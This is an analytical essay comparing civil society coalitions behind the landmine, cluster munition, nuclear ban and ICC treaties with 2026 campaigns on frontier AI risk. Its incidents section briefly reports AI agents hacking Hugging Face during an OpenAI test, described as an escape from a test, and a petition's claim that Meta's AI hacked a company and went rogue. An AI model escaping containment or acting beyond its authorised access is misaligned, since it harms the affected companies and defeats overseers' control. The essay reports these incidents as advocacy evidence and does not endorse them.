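# Lessons from Arms Control Civil Society Coalitions for AI Safety Advocacy

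## How treaties are negotiated and what campaign coalitions can change

An arms control coalition is a lasting alliance of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for one treaty or policy under a common demand. Since the early 1990s, such coalitions have worked for treaties to ban landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and to regulate the arms trade. A similar coalition worked for the International Criminal Court. Most of the weapons campaigns belong to a tradition that its members call humanitarian disarmament, which seeks to restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than to keep a balance between armed states. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman, 2018), a summary of a Harvard conference of campaigners and academics, dates the tradition to the mid-1990s and the campaign against landmines.

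Some people who worry about the most capable AI systems want to use these methods, and a few already work on arms control too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on advanced AI, also joined the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Its founder, the MIT machine learning specialist Max Tegmark, was among the critics when UN talks on those weapons ended in November 2026 with no promise of binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Whether the methods would work for advanced AI depends first on what a coalition can change in a treaty, and when.

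### From agenda to entry into force

A treaty begins when governments put a problem on the agenda of an international body, usually a UN committee or a conference of the parties to an older treaty. NGOs don't need permission to work at this stage. They publish field research, brief diplomats and talk to the press, sometimes for years. Campaigners formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, four years before negotiations on a ban began.

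States next adopt a mandate, which authorises talks and usually sets their subject, forum and deadline. A mandate to "negotiate" a treaty commits states at least to trying to reach one, which a mandate to "discuss" a weapon does not. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and states had a finished text by July 2017. Only states decide on a mandate, but NGOs can usually watch the open meetings, hand out papers and speak when the chair gives observers time.

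The chair then circulates a draft, delegations propose changes, and disputed words stay in square brackets until one side gives way. At this stage, delegations work out the treaty's definitions, prohibitions and exceptions, its duties to victims, its verification measures and its rules for entry into force. NGOs can write clauses, but a delegation has to formally propose them. Hard bargaining also tends to move into closed sessions, which observers cannot attend. Campaigners can get into these sessions if a government appoints them as advisers to its delegation, but they then attend on that government's terms and cannot easily contradict it in public.

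NGOs depend on states for every kind of access. Those that wanted to attend the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026, had about seven weeks to register, according to the United Nations' *NGO Registration* page. Governments can also contest the right to speak. Before a UN weapons conference that same month, diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). The main target was the European Union, but NGOs also speak as observers. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

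The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a treaty's text. NGOs have no vote on adoption, and it does not bind any state. A state first signs, which signals intent and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose, and then ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. A state that missed the signing period can accede in one step. Ratification can come long after signing. The Marshall Islands signed the landmine treaty in December 1997 and ratified it in March 2025, according to the United Nations' record of the treaty's signatures and ratifications. After adoption, NGO work moves to national capitals and looks much like ordinary lobbying.

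Even after a coalition wins strong wording in a draft treaty, states can strip away part of its meaning when they ratify. In declarations attached to the landmine treaty, Canada, the United Kingdom, Poland and several others interpreted the ban on "assistance" as not covering mere participation in joint operations with armies outside the treaty.

A treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The nuclear ban was to take effect 90 days after the fiftieth ratification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Honduras became the fiftieth state to ratify on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' record of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Once a treaty is in force, its parties meet to review how it is working, NGOs monitor compliance, and states may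 withdraw. In 2025, five European states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

### Consensus and voting

What a coalition has to do depends on the decision rule. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no state objects, so each state has a veto. The usual alternative is adoption by two-thirds of the states present and voting, which is also the default for treaty conferences in international law.

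Suppose 100 states negotiate a ban. Ninety favour it, three firmly oppose it and seven take no position. Under consensus, silence counts as assent, so the seven do not block the treaty, but the three can. The ninety then have to rewrite the text until the three stop objecting, or there is no treaty. In a vote, the seven abstain and are not counted, so a two-thirds majority is 62 of the remaining 93 votes. The ban passes with 90. To defeat it, the opponents would have to persuade 29 supporters to vote against it.

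Under consensus, a coalition has to persuade the three most hostile governments, while under voting it has to keep a large majority together, which is far easier for a group of NGOs. But a vote cannot make the three join. If those three are the holder states, meaning those that own most of the weapon or host most of the developers of a technology, the ninety have a strong text that binds everyone except the governments that matter most to the problem. Defenders of consensus make roughly this argument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a paper in which Russia held that talks on autonomous weapons must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests, within the consensus framework.

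Campaigners have encountered the consensus rule most often in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The main convention contains general rules, and five separate protocols restrict particular weapons. A state can join some protocols and not others. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and assign technical work between conferences to a Group of Governmental Experts. They must agree by consensus both to start negotiating a new protocol and to adopt it.

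The review conference of November 2026 shows how the consensus rule can weaken a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted the treaty, and part of the account rests on what delegates said in corridors, but JURIST reports the same outcome, a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument whose legal status is left open. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. If all of them are CCW parties, they make up 77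 per cent of the membership. That would have met a two-thirds threshold if the states that were only open to negotiating had also voted yes.

### Four methods and seven cases

Coalitions have responded to this problem in several ways. Insider engagement means influencing a negotiation by taking part in it, through expert papers, draft text, advice to delegations and lobbying at the talks. A boycott means refusing to take part in a process, or to deal with an institution or company, to deny it legitimacy, labour or money. A parallel process is a negotiation that willing states set up outside the established forum, usually to escape a veto. Partnership with like-minded states means working with governments that share the treaty goal, especially the core group, the few that organise the work.

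The table sets out the main cases. Party counts are the latest available, with rounded figures where the number has been shifting.

| Case | Coalition (year formed) | Forum | Decision rule | Result | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | No standing coalition; Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross pressed the case | CCW review conference | Consensus | Protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind | About 110 (2025) |
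| Landmines, 1997 | International Campaign to Ban Landmines (1992) | Ottawa Process, outside the UN | Two-thirds vote available, not needed | Ban on anti-personnel mines | 162 (2026) |
| International Criminal Court, 1998 | Coalition for the International Criminal Court (1995) | UN conference in Rome | Vote: 120 to 7, 21 abstentions | Permanent court for the gravest crimes | About 125 (2025) |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Cluster Munition Coalition (2003) | Oslo Process, outside the UN | Two-thirds vote available, not needed | Ban | 111 (April 2025) |
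| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Control Arms (2003) | UN conferences, then the General Assembly | Consensus failed; Assembly vote of 154 to 3, 23 abstentions | Rules on arms transfers, no ban on a weapon | About 115 (2025) |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (2007) | UN conference set up by the General Assembly | Vote: 122 to 1, 1 abstention | Ban | 74 (2025) |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2012 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2012), now Stop Killer Robots | CCW | Consensus | No treaty; experts to elaborate an instrument by 2028 | None |

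The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). An earlier version of the UN record showed 166 because it still included the five departing states and did not yet include Lebanon. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Universalization Status by Region* (2025) lists 111 parties, 12 states that have signed but not ratified, and one that has left. The nuclear figure comes from Beyond Nuclear's *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*, written when Ghana ratified. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) reports that 101 states had signed or joined by November 2026, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states had.

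Negotiators reached only one ban in this table by consensus, on a laser weapon that armies had barely begun to deploy. Every other treaty came from a forum that allowed voting, or moved to one after consensus failed. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and campaigners may have chosen voting forums for causes that already had enough support to win a vote.

### How to tell whether a coalition changed a text

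A treaty that matches a coalition's demands is weak evidence that the coalition influenced it, because governments may have wanted the same thing. Scholars who study NGO influence therefore try to trace how a demand led to a clause. They compare successive drafts with dated NGO papers, looking for wording that appears in the papers before it appears in the drafts. They interview the diplomats who proposed the change, and preferably some who opposed it. Finally, they consider what states would have done without the coalition.

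The last step is hard, as the duty to help victims in the cluster munitions treaty shows. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the landmine campaign, told the Harvard conference that this duty elaborated on one in the landmine treaty, the first disarmament treaty to address victims expressly. If the later clause is stronger, the coalition may have brought about the change, or diplomats may have started from the nearest precedent and improved it. Comparing drafts would show when the wording changed, but finding out why would require interviews or internal government papers.

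It is also hard to tell from comparing these campaigns how much NGO pressure or a committed government sponsor would have achieved alone, because each campaign had both. Canada backed the landmine coalition, Norway backed the cluster munitions coalition, and the United Kingdom backed the arms trade campaign.

Much of the literature comes from people who took part in the campaigns, and it tends to credit the campaigns generously. In *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School writes that the movement "has produced" the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and the arms trade. Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, share the credit between civil society and like-minded states, but they too draw on interviews and discussions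 with practitioners. The expert workshop that Docherty and colleagues summarise brought together about 25 people, including the heads of seven campaigns. The summary's list of the outside organisations represented includes no governments.

Campaigners can overstate their success without acting in bad faith. They see their own meetings but not the argument inside a defence ministry that may have settled the matter. They also need to keep donors and volunteers hopeful, and friendly governments gain legitimacy by sharing the credit. This leads to small exaggerations. The 98 states that JURIST describes as "supporting or open to negotiating" a binding instrument all become supporters in Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Beyond Nuclear writes that the anti-nuclear campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize "for securing the Treaty", but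 the Nobel citation spoke of its efforts to achieve one.

Comparing treaty drafts can also understate a coalition's influence, because its most important work may be persuading governments to treat a weapon as a humanitarian problem before any draft exists.

### Frontier AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Frontier AI risk is the chance that these systems cause very large-scale harm. People might misuse them, for instance to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Developers might also lose control of a system that pursues aims nobody intended and that nobody can correct or switch off. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement, could leave little time to notice either problem. Autonomous weapons overlap only partly with frontier AI risk, because a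 drone that picks its own targets can run on a fairly modest model, and people object to it for doing what its makers intended. A treaty on frontier AI would have to restrict general-purpose systems, even though most of their uses are harmless. It could perhaps cover only systems at or above a capability threshold, which is a measurable level of AI ability at which an agreed duty or prohibition begins to apply.

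## Choosing the harm, the evidence and the demand

Until the early 1990s, governments mostly left landmines to soldiers and defence officials. Campaigners who want a treaty have to change that kind of arrangement before any state will propose a mandate to negotiate one. They pick one of the many harms that war causes, collect evidence that ties it to a particular weapon, and make a demand that a minister can accept or refuse. Most later weapons campaigns copied this approach from the landmine campaign.

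### How six organisations built the case against landmines

*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces the campaign to ban landmines back to 1989, when Raphael McGrath, a British specialist in wartime relief, founded the Mines Advisory Group to help people in Afghanistan and Cambodia. In 1991 Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation hired Jody Williams to organise a larger campaign. The two groups met in New York in October 1992 with Medico International, Handicap International, Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch, and the six formed a steering committee.

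Some of the six organizations cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, and others investigated abuses, but all had come across the same injuries. *The Coward's War*, a 1991 field study of Cambodia by Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, estimated that one in every 236 Cambodians was an amputee. Surgeons from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the wounds in medical journals. A buried mine tends to tear off the foot and drive soil and bits of shoe up into the leg, so the surgeon often has to amputate above the original wound. Campaigners added yearly counts of victims, estimates of lost farmland and accounts of the strain on hospitals.

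Some of the numbers on landmines were poor. In 1994 the US State Department estimated that up to 110 million mines were in the ground, and in 1998 it cut that estimate to between 60 and 70 million. This did the campaign little damage, because anyone who visited a hospital in Cambodia could see the amputees. Survivors also spoke for themselves. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997.

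The campaign turned to retired officers because doctors and survivors could not settle whether armies needed mines. Faure-Brac's *ICBL (1999) Report by Human Rights Watch*, a peace activist's notes on the campaign's methods, describes an open letter to the US president signed by fifteen retired military figures, sponsored by the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and published in the New York Times. In 1996 the ICRC published a retired British brigadier's study of conflicts since 1940, which found no case where anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome.

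The campaign had one demand, a total ban on making, stockpiling and using antipersonnel mines. The leaders of the ICRC, an ally, at first wanted to require mines that destroy themselves after a set time, and endorsed a ban only in February 1994, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen recount. That requirement would have saved lives if the devices had worked. But it would also have let rich armies keep their mines, and somebody would have had to check how often the mechanism failed. A total ban was easier to explain and to police, because any mine an inspector found would be a violation.

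### Shifting the burden of proof

The political scientist Richard Price offered an influential explanation of the campaign's success in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Those who want to ban a weapon normally have to prove that it does more harm than good. Outsiders struggle to do this because the answer depends on military judgement and armies keep much of the information secret. Price argued that campaigners reversed the burden of proof. They first publicised the harm until few people doubted it. They then tied the case against mines to a principle that governments already professed, that armies must not harm civilians indiscriminately. Price calls this technique grafting. Finally, they asked each government to explain publicly why it needed the weapon.

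Most governments had no good answer ready. *A Bloodless War*, an E-International Relations essay on the campaign, makes the same argument and adds that campaigners avoided settings such as NATO, where officials would have judged the case on military grounds.

Price's account fits the states that gave up mines better than those that kept them. The United States answered the question by pointing to the defence of South Korea, and stayed out of the treaty. A government that can name a plausible use for a weapon can meet the burden of proof, at least with its own voters. The technique therefore probably works best against weapons of modest military value, which is why the retired officers mattered so much.

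### Who decides which causes get a campaign

Many harmful weapons never attract a campaign. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) found that campaigners since the early 1990s had ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they had helped to ban. Carpenter argues that this is because a few well-connected organisations, chiefly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC in this field, vet new causes. Smaller groups follow when these organisations take up an issue, and the issues they decline usually stay obscure. In Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms*, Carpenter writes that support from "superpowers" like Human Rights Watch partly explains the landmine, cluster munitions and small arms campaigns' close ties to the wider human security network.

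A small group of specialists had warned about autonomous weapons since 2004, but other campaigners virtually ignored the group until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen accept that large organisations matter but argue that Carpenter overrates their control and that individual professionals steer the choice of cause. The ICRC knew more about mine injuries than anyone, yet it joined the call for a ban well after six other groups had started it. The professionals they describe know the treaties and the diplomats, move between NGOs, governments and UN bodies, and look for new problems that suit their skills. John Borrie, for instance, went from New Zealand's disarmament mission to the ICRC's arms division and then to the UN's disarmament research institute. Mary Wareham, who helped Williams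 coordinate the landmine campaign, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that cluster munitions had seemed an obvious next target. The Cluster Munition Coalition's first steering group was the landmine committee plus one other organisation.

The evidence for this comes from links between campaign websites, interviews and career histories. Links show that two organisations have a relationship, but not who made a decision, so the argument relies mostly on the interviews and career histories. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because when a large NGO adopts a cause, a single employee may have persuaded it to.

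On either account, campaigners consider more than how much harm a weapon does. Small arms kill far more people than cluster munitions, but the coalition that formed against them in 1998 could not agree on the problem or the remedy. Amnesty International and the ICRC treated small arms as a matter of human rights and the laws of war, Oxfam saw them as an obstacle to development, and other members wanted to talk about preventing conflict. Amnesty and Oxfam wanted a treaty regulating arms transfers, while Human Rights Watch worried about the American gun lobby. In 2003 Amnesty and Oxfam set up a separate coalition, Control Arms, to campaign for the treaty, which states adopted ten years later.

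### What the AI coalitions ask for

Between September 2025 and September 2026, campaigners on frontier AI issued five prominent joint statements. The earliest was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning bans on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit. The organisers offer ten examples, including AI control over nuclear launches and systems that can copy themselves without permission, but they do not campaign for any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This may have made it easier for people inside the industry to sign. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai as an organisation.

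The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its one sentence is a call to prohibit the development of AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. The early supporters listed in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, range from the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and include Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

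The institute also helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition ratified in New Orleans in January and published in March. It contains more than thirty principles, on subjects as different as monopolies, addictive chatbots, legal personhood for AI and the prohibition on superintelligence. Bannon and Rice signed again, alongside trade unions, evangelical leaders and parents' groups.

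Two more statements followed in September 2026. CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can happen safely. It proposes turning the limits that AI companies already set for themselves into a common threshold that outsiders verify. Five days later, a group of more than 60 organisations and experts, made up largely of digital rights and free expression organisations, called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text, and the number of supporters comes from Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

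| Statement | What the signatories want | Of whom | By when | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on red lines, with the lines left open | Governments | End of 2026 | More than 300 public figures and 90 organisations, including some AI company staff |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | Nobody named | No date | 71,390 signatures, including scientists, religious leaders and politicians of left and right |
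| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | More than thirty principles, among them the prohibition on superintelligence, child protection and company liability | Mostly AI companies, with lawmakers implied | No date | Unions, faith groups, parents' groups, AI safety groups and many small organisations |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement, 24 September 2026 | A limit on self-improvement, an authority with enforcement powers, independent audits and incident reporting | Governments | Negotiations to open now | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by 28 September |
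| Moratorium call, 29 September 2026 | A halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, with five conditions for lifting it | Governments, companies and investors | Immediately | More than 60 organisations and experts |

### Rival demands

A government could accept any one of these demands and reject the others, because they restrict different things. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's products on sale. The moratorium would cover any "advanced or autonomous" model with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, which could well include products already in use. A limit on self-improvement would fall mainly on research inside the companies, and most users might never notice it.

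Supporters who sign the same demand do not always agree on what it means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The six founders of the landmine campaign did not disagree in this way about the word "ban".

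Other coalitions work on different harms. In July 2026, more than 50 organisations and experts urged governments to adopt ten measures to protect children, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). The same month, over 200 economists, researchers and executives urged preparation for economic upheaval, as CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports. A separate letter, described by Fortune (2026), called for tools to verify that any slowdown was real and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

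Campaigners also disagree about how to respond to AI companies' calls for a slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI firms to coordinate one, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). The moratorium's supporters welcomed such statements as a significant admission. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) was warier. The digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, accepted that the technology was dangerous but wanted strict regulation that would also hold the companies to account for harm they had already done.

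There is some common ground, since most of these texts mention recursive self-improvement. The red-lines organisers give significant self-improvement without human authorisation as an example of what to prohibit, and the Pro-Human signatories oppose systems that can "autonomously self-improve". The moratorium's supporters would prohibit self-improvement that might outpace efforts to contain it. Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to halt recursive self-improvement. But a halt, a limit and a ban on unauthorised self-improvement are three different rules, and negotiators would have to choose among them.

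The same organisations keep appearing, much as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen would predict. The Future of Life Institute organised or coordinated two of the five statements, signed the one on self-improvement, and sits on the steering committee of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a further alliance of more than 50 organisations. It is the closest thing this field has to a gatekeeper. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the ICRC, which are gatekeepers in humanitarian disarmament, are all missing from the published organisation lists of the red-lines call, the Pro-Human Declaration and the self-improvement statement. The ICRC's absence probably means little, because it guards its neutrality and seldom signs joint appeals, but if Carpenter is right, the absence of the other two is a real weakness.

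### Incidents in place of casualties

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Campaigners quickly used the hack in their advocacy. Aguirre cites it as the background to a 21 September warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that safeguards were "unravelling". On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. It is unclear how much of this was due to the hack, since company leaders had also been issuing warnings that month.

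WeMove Europe's August petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), opens with a different case, in which Meta's AI "hacked a real company". Its organisers call this the third time in a few weeks that an AI system has gone rogue, and ask the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. They are obviously counting incidents to make several events look like a pattern.

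AI incidents have an advantage over landmine injuries because they get attention quickly. Foreign ministries noticed mines only after years of surgical reports and field studies. AI incidents also surprise their developers, who then find it awkward to deny that anything is wrong.

In other respects, incidents like the Hugging Face hack are much weaker evidence than mine injuries. A mine that maims a farmer is working as designed, so better engineering does not remove the objection unless it changes the weapon itself. The Hugging Face hack was an escape from a test, so the natural response is better containment, which OpenAI can promise, and perhaps inspectors to check it. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence must also argue that similar failures will become catastrophic and impossible to correct as the systems improve. That argument may be right, but the number of past hacks cannot prove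 it.

The Mines Advisory Group could send its own staff to a minefield, and a Red Cross surgeon could count the patients on a ward. AI campaigners depend on others for their information, because most of the records of an AI test belong to the company that ran it. This helps explain why AI Safety Connect and its partners ask for auditors who can set the scope of an investigation and publish their findings, and why the moratorium's supporters want companies to disclose serious incidents and failed tests. Landmine campaigners gathered their evidence before seeking a treaty, but AI campaigners may have to win disclosure rules before they can gather comparable evidence.

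Few of the 2026 incidents have produced a victim who could speak at a conference. The closest counterparts to landmine survivors are bereaved parents such as Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide and signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Their testimony is powerful, but it concerns chatbots and children, so it supports age limits, safety testing and liability far more directly than it supports a ban on superintelligence. The harm with the best evidence is therefore different from the harm that worries many AI safety groups most. If a campaign uses the first to argue for action on the second, opponents can reply that a child safety law would be enough.

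A campaign can succeed without victims. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and the campaign against autonomous weapons also began without a group of survivors. Both campaigns could at least point to a recognisable weapon and describe what it would do to a person.

Polls supply some of the missing evidence, though campaigners sometimes overstate the results. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its superintelligence statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which Hardin quotes beside the figures. But the other 95 per cent presumably included some people with no opinion, and those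 who wanted some regulation did not necessarily oppose the race.

### Have AI campaigners shifted the burden of proof?

AI campaigners have written the reversal that Price described into their demands. The prohibition on superintelligence would last until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. WeMove Europe wants companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before they build or release them. The moratorium would remain until companies and governments met all five conditions.

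Several AI developers now say publicly that their technology is dangerous and should advance more slowly. The retired officers in the landmine campaign went further and testified that armies could manage without mines. Very few AI insiders say that the world can manage without more capable AI. Many believe it will cure diseases, and the signatories of the superintelligence statement expect AI tools to bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". Companies and governments can also argue that they need more capable AI to compete with China. Fortune describes a long-held belief that a pause would hand China the advantage. The United States argued similarly that it needed landmines to defend South Korea.

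The burden of proof has also changed from showing need to showing safety. An army could try to show that it needed mines by citing past wars, but a developer would have to show that a system nobody has yet built will be safe. Supporters think this is fair, given what could go wrong. Opponents can reply that no evidence would satisfy everyone, so a conditional prohibition might become permanent without anybody having voted for that.

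### A broad coalition or a precise demand

Loose demands make sense when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like. The red-lines organisers held six workshops in five countries during the campaign's first months, and the same six kinds of risk came up at each one. If they had insisted on a threshold at the start, they might have lost some of the diplomats and company researchers who took part. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists high policy uncertainty among the conditions that help security campaigns, along with the chance to reframe an issue, ample resources and strategic partnerships. An uncertain government has not yet committed to a position. But Carpenter, in a Duck of Minerva review of Krause's work, notes that the same conditions also help opponents frame the issue their way.

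A loosely worded text can also unite people who could never agree on a bill. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the coalition behind the Pro-Human Declaration includes conservatives, progressives, unions and faith groups. That breadth could do a lot to persuade American politicians, who have more power over the leading AI companies than any UN body.

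A broad demand, however, commits its supporters to very little. Those who signed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Governments can likewise declare that humans must control AI, a view nearly everyone shares, without accepting any duty. The disagreements return once somebody has to draft a rule, as they did in the small arms coalition.

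A precise demand exposes those disagreements early, lets journalists see whether a government has agreed, and gives a friendly delegation something to propose. The landmine campaign had a precise demand and a very large membership, so a narrow demand does not require a small coalition. It helped that everyone knew what a mine was, whereas experts could argue for years about whether a given AI system qualifies as "superintelligence".

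A precise demand can also fail. In early 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* recalls that the letter made headlines but did not slow the industry. No government was ready to impose such a pause.

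The history of the weapons campaigns supports starting with a loose demand and tightening it later more than it supports using only a loose or only a strict one. The Cluster Munition Coalition first called for a moratorium. Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group had initially opposed a ban, Human Rights Watch partly because many users of cluster munitions were not properly applying existing laws. The coalition soon adopted the landmine campaign's demand for a complete ban, and its members came to support it. CeSIA and The Future Society have followed a similar course. In 2025 they asked for red lines without choosing any, and a year later they chose recursive self-improvement. Their statement still contains no figure for how much self-improvement is too much, and its first signatories were mostly AI safety specialists. About three months before the red-lines deadline, the two organisations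 were still asking governments to open negotiations.

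## Working inside official negotiations

Once governments agree to negotiate, a coalition has to turn its demand into clauses that delegations will propose and defend. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court spent more than three years doing this before states adopted the court's statute in Rome in July 1998.

In 1994 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a draft statute for an international criminal court and recommended a conference to adopt it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States resisted, and the General Assembly set up a committee to study the question instead. About thirty NGOs formed the Coalition for the International Criminal Court in February 1995. William Pace of the World Federalist Movement, who convened the coalition, writes that NGOs blamed the delay partly on their own poor coordination. When the Rome conference opened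 in June 1998, the coalition had more than 800 member organisations, 236 of them accredited to attend.

The NGOs' access was never guaranteed. In August 1996 a few delegations challenged their presence at the preparatory talks, and governments had to confirm it in a closed meeting. The decision also let NGOs talk to delegates in the room before and after meetings. For Rome, the General Assembly passed a resolution, listed by Global Policy Forum, asking the Secretary-General to invite NGOs.

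### How the coalition worked at Rome

The conference divided the statute among working groups that often met at the same time, so the coalition split into teams to follow them. Pace lists twelve teams, covering subjects such as the definitions of crimes, the ways a case could begin, penalties, financing and the final clauses. Team members took notes in open sessions. When a working group met in private, they questioned friendly delegates afterwards, sometimes several times a day, and checked their accounts against each other. They gave the resulting reports to other NGOs and also to delegates, because many governments had sent too few people to follow every meeting.

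The secretariat took no position on disputed clauses, many of which divided the coalition's own members, and left advocacy to those members. The steering committee drafted the coalition's eleven common principles because 800 organisations would have struggled to write a text together.

The teams also tallied states' positions. In July the conference leadership circulated papers with a shrinking list of options and asked states to comment. The coalition recorded each statement and published the totals as "virtual votes". On 13 July it reported 63 states in favour of a prosecutor who could open cases independently and 13 against. Human Rights Watch's *Rome Majority Favors Strong International Court* (1998) used earlier totals to urge the majority not to give way to American threats. Richard Dicker, who led the organisation's work on the court, later called the counting the NGOs' greatest single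 contribution. Negotiators tend to watch the powerful states, and the totals showed hesitant governments how many others agreed with them. The totals covered only states that had spoken, and the coalition wanted a particular result, but delegates faxed the figures home, so they evidently trusted them.

Some NGO lawyers worked directly for governments. No Peace Without Justice, an Italian group, supplied experts to seven delegations, including those of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Sierra Leone and Senegal. That February, it had organised a conference in Dakar with the Senegalese government, at which 25 African states called for a fair, effective and independent court, according to No Peace Without Justice (2023). Lending lawyers to small states helped them take part in more meetings, and it also brought people with views of their own into the delegations. Andrew Clapham, a law professor who advised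 the Solomon Islands, pursued a cause of his own when he tried and failed to let the court prosecute companies as well as people.

### The independent prosecutor

The 1994 draft let only member states or the UN Security Council start a case. Amnesty International objected that year and proposed a prosecutor who could act alone, but it put the idea deep inside a long report. A few European governments raised it cautiously in 1995. Over the next two years, many NGOs published papers making the same proposal and citing precedents from human rights treaties, and an Amnesty representative came to call it the campaign's "collective bottom line".

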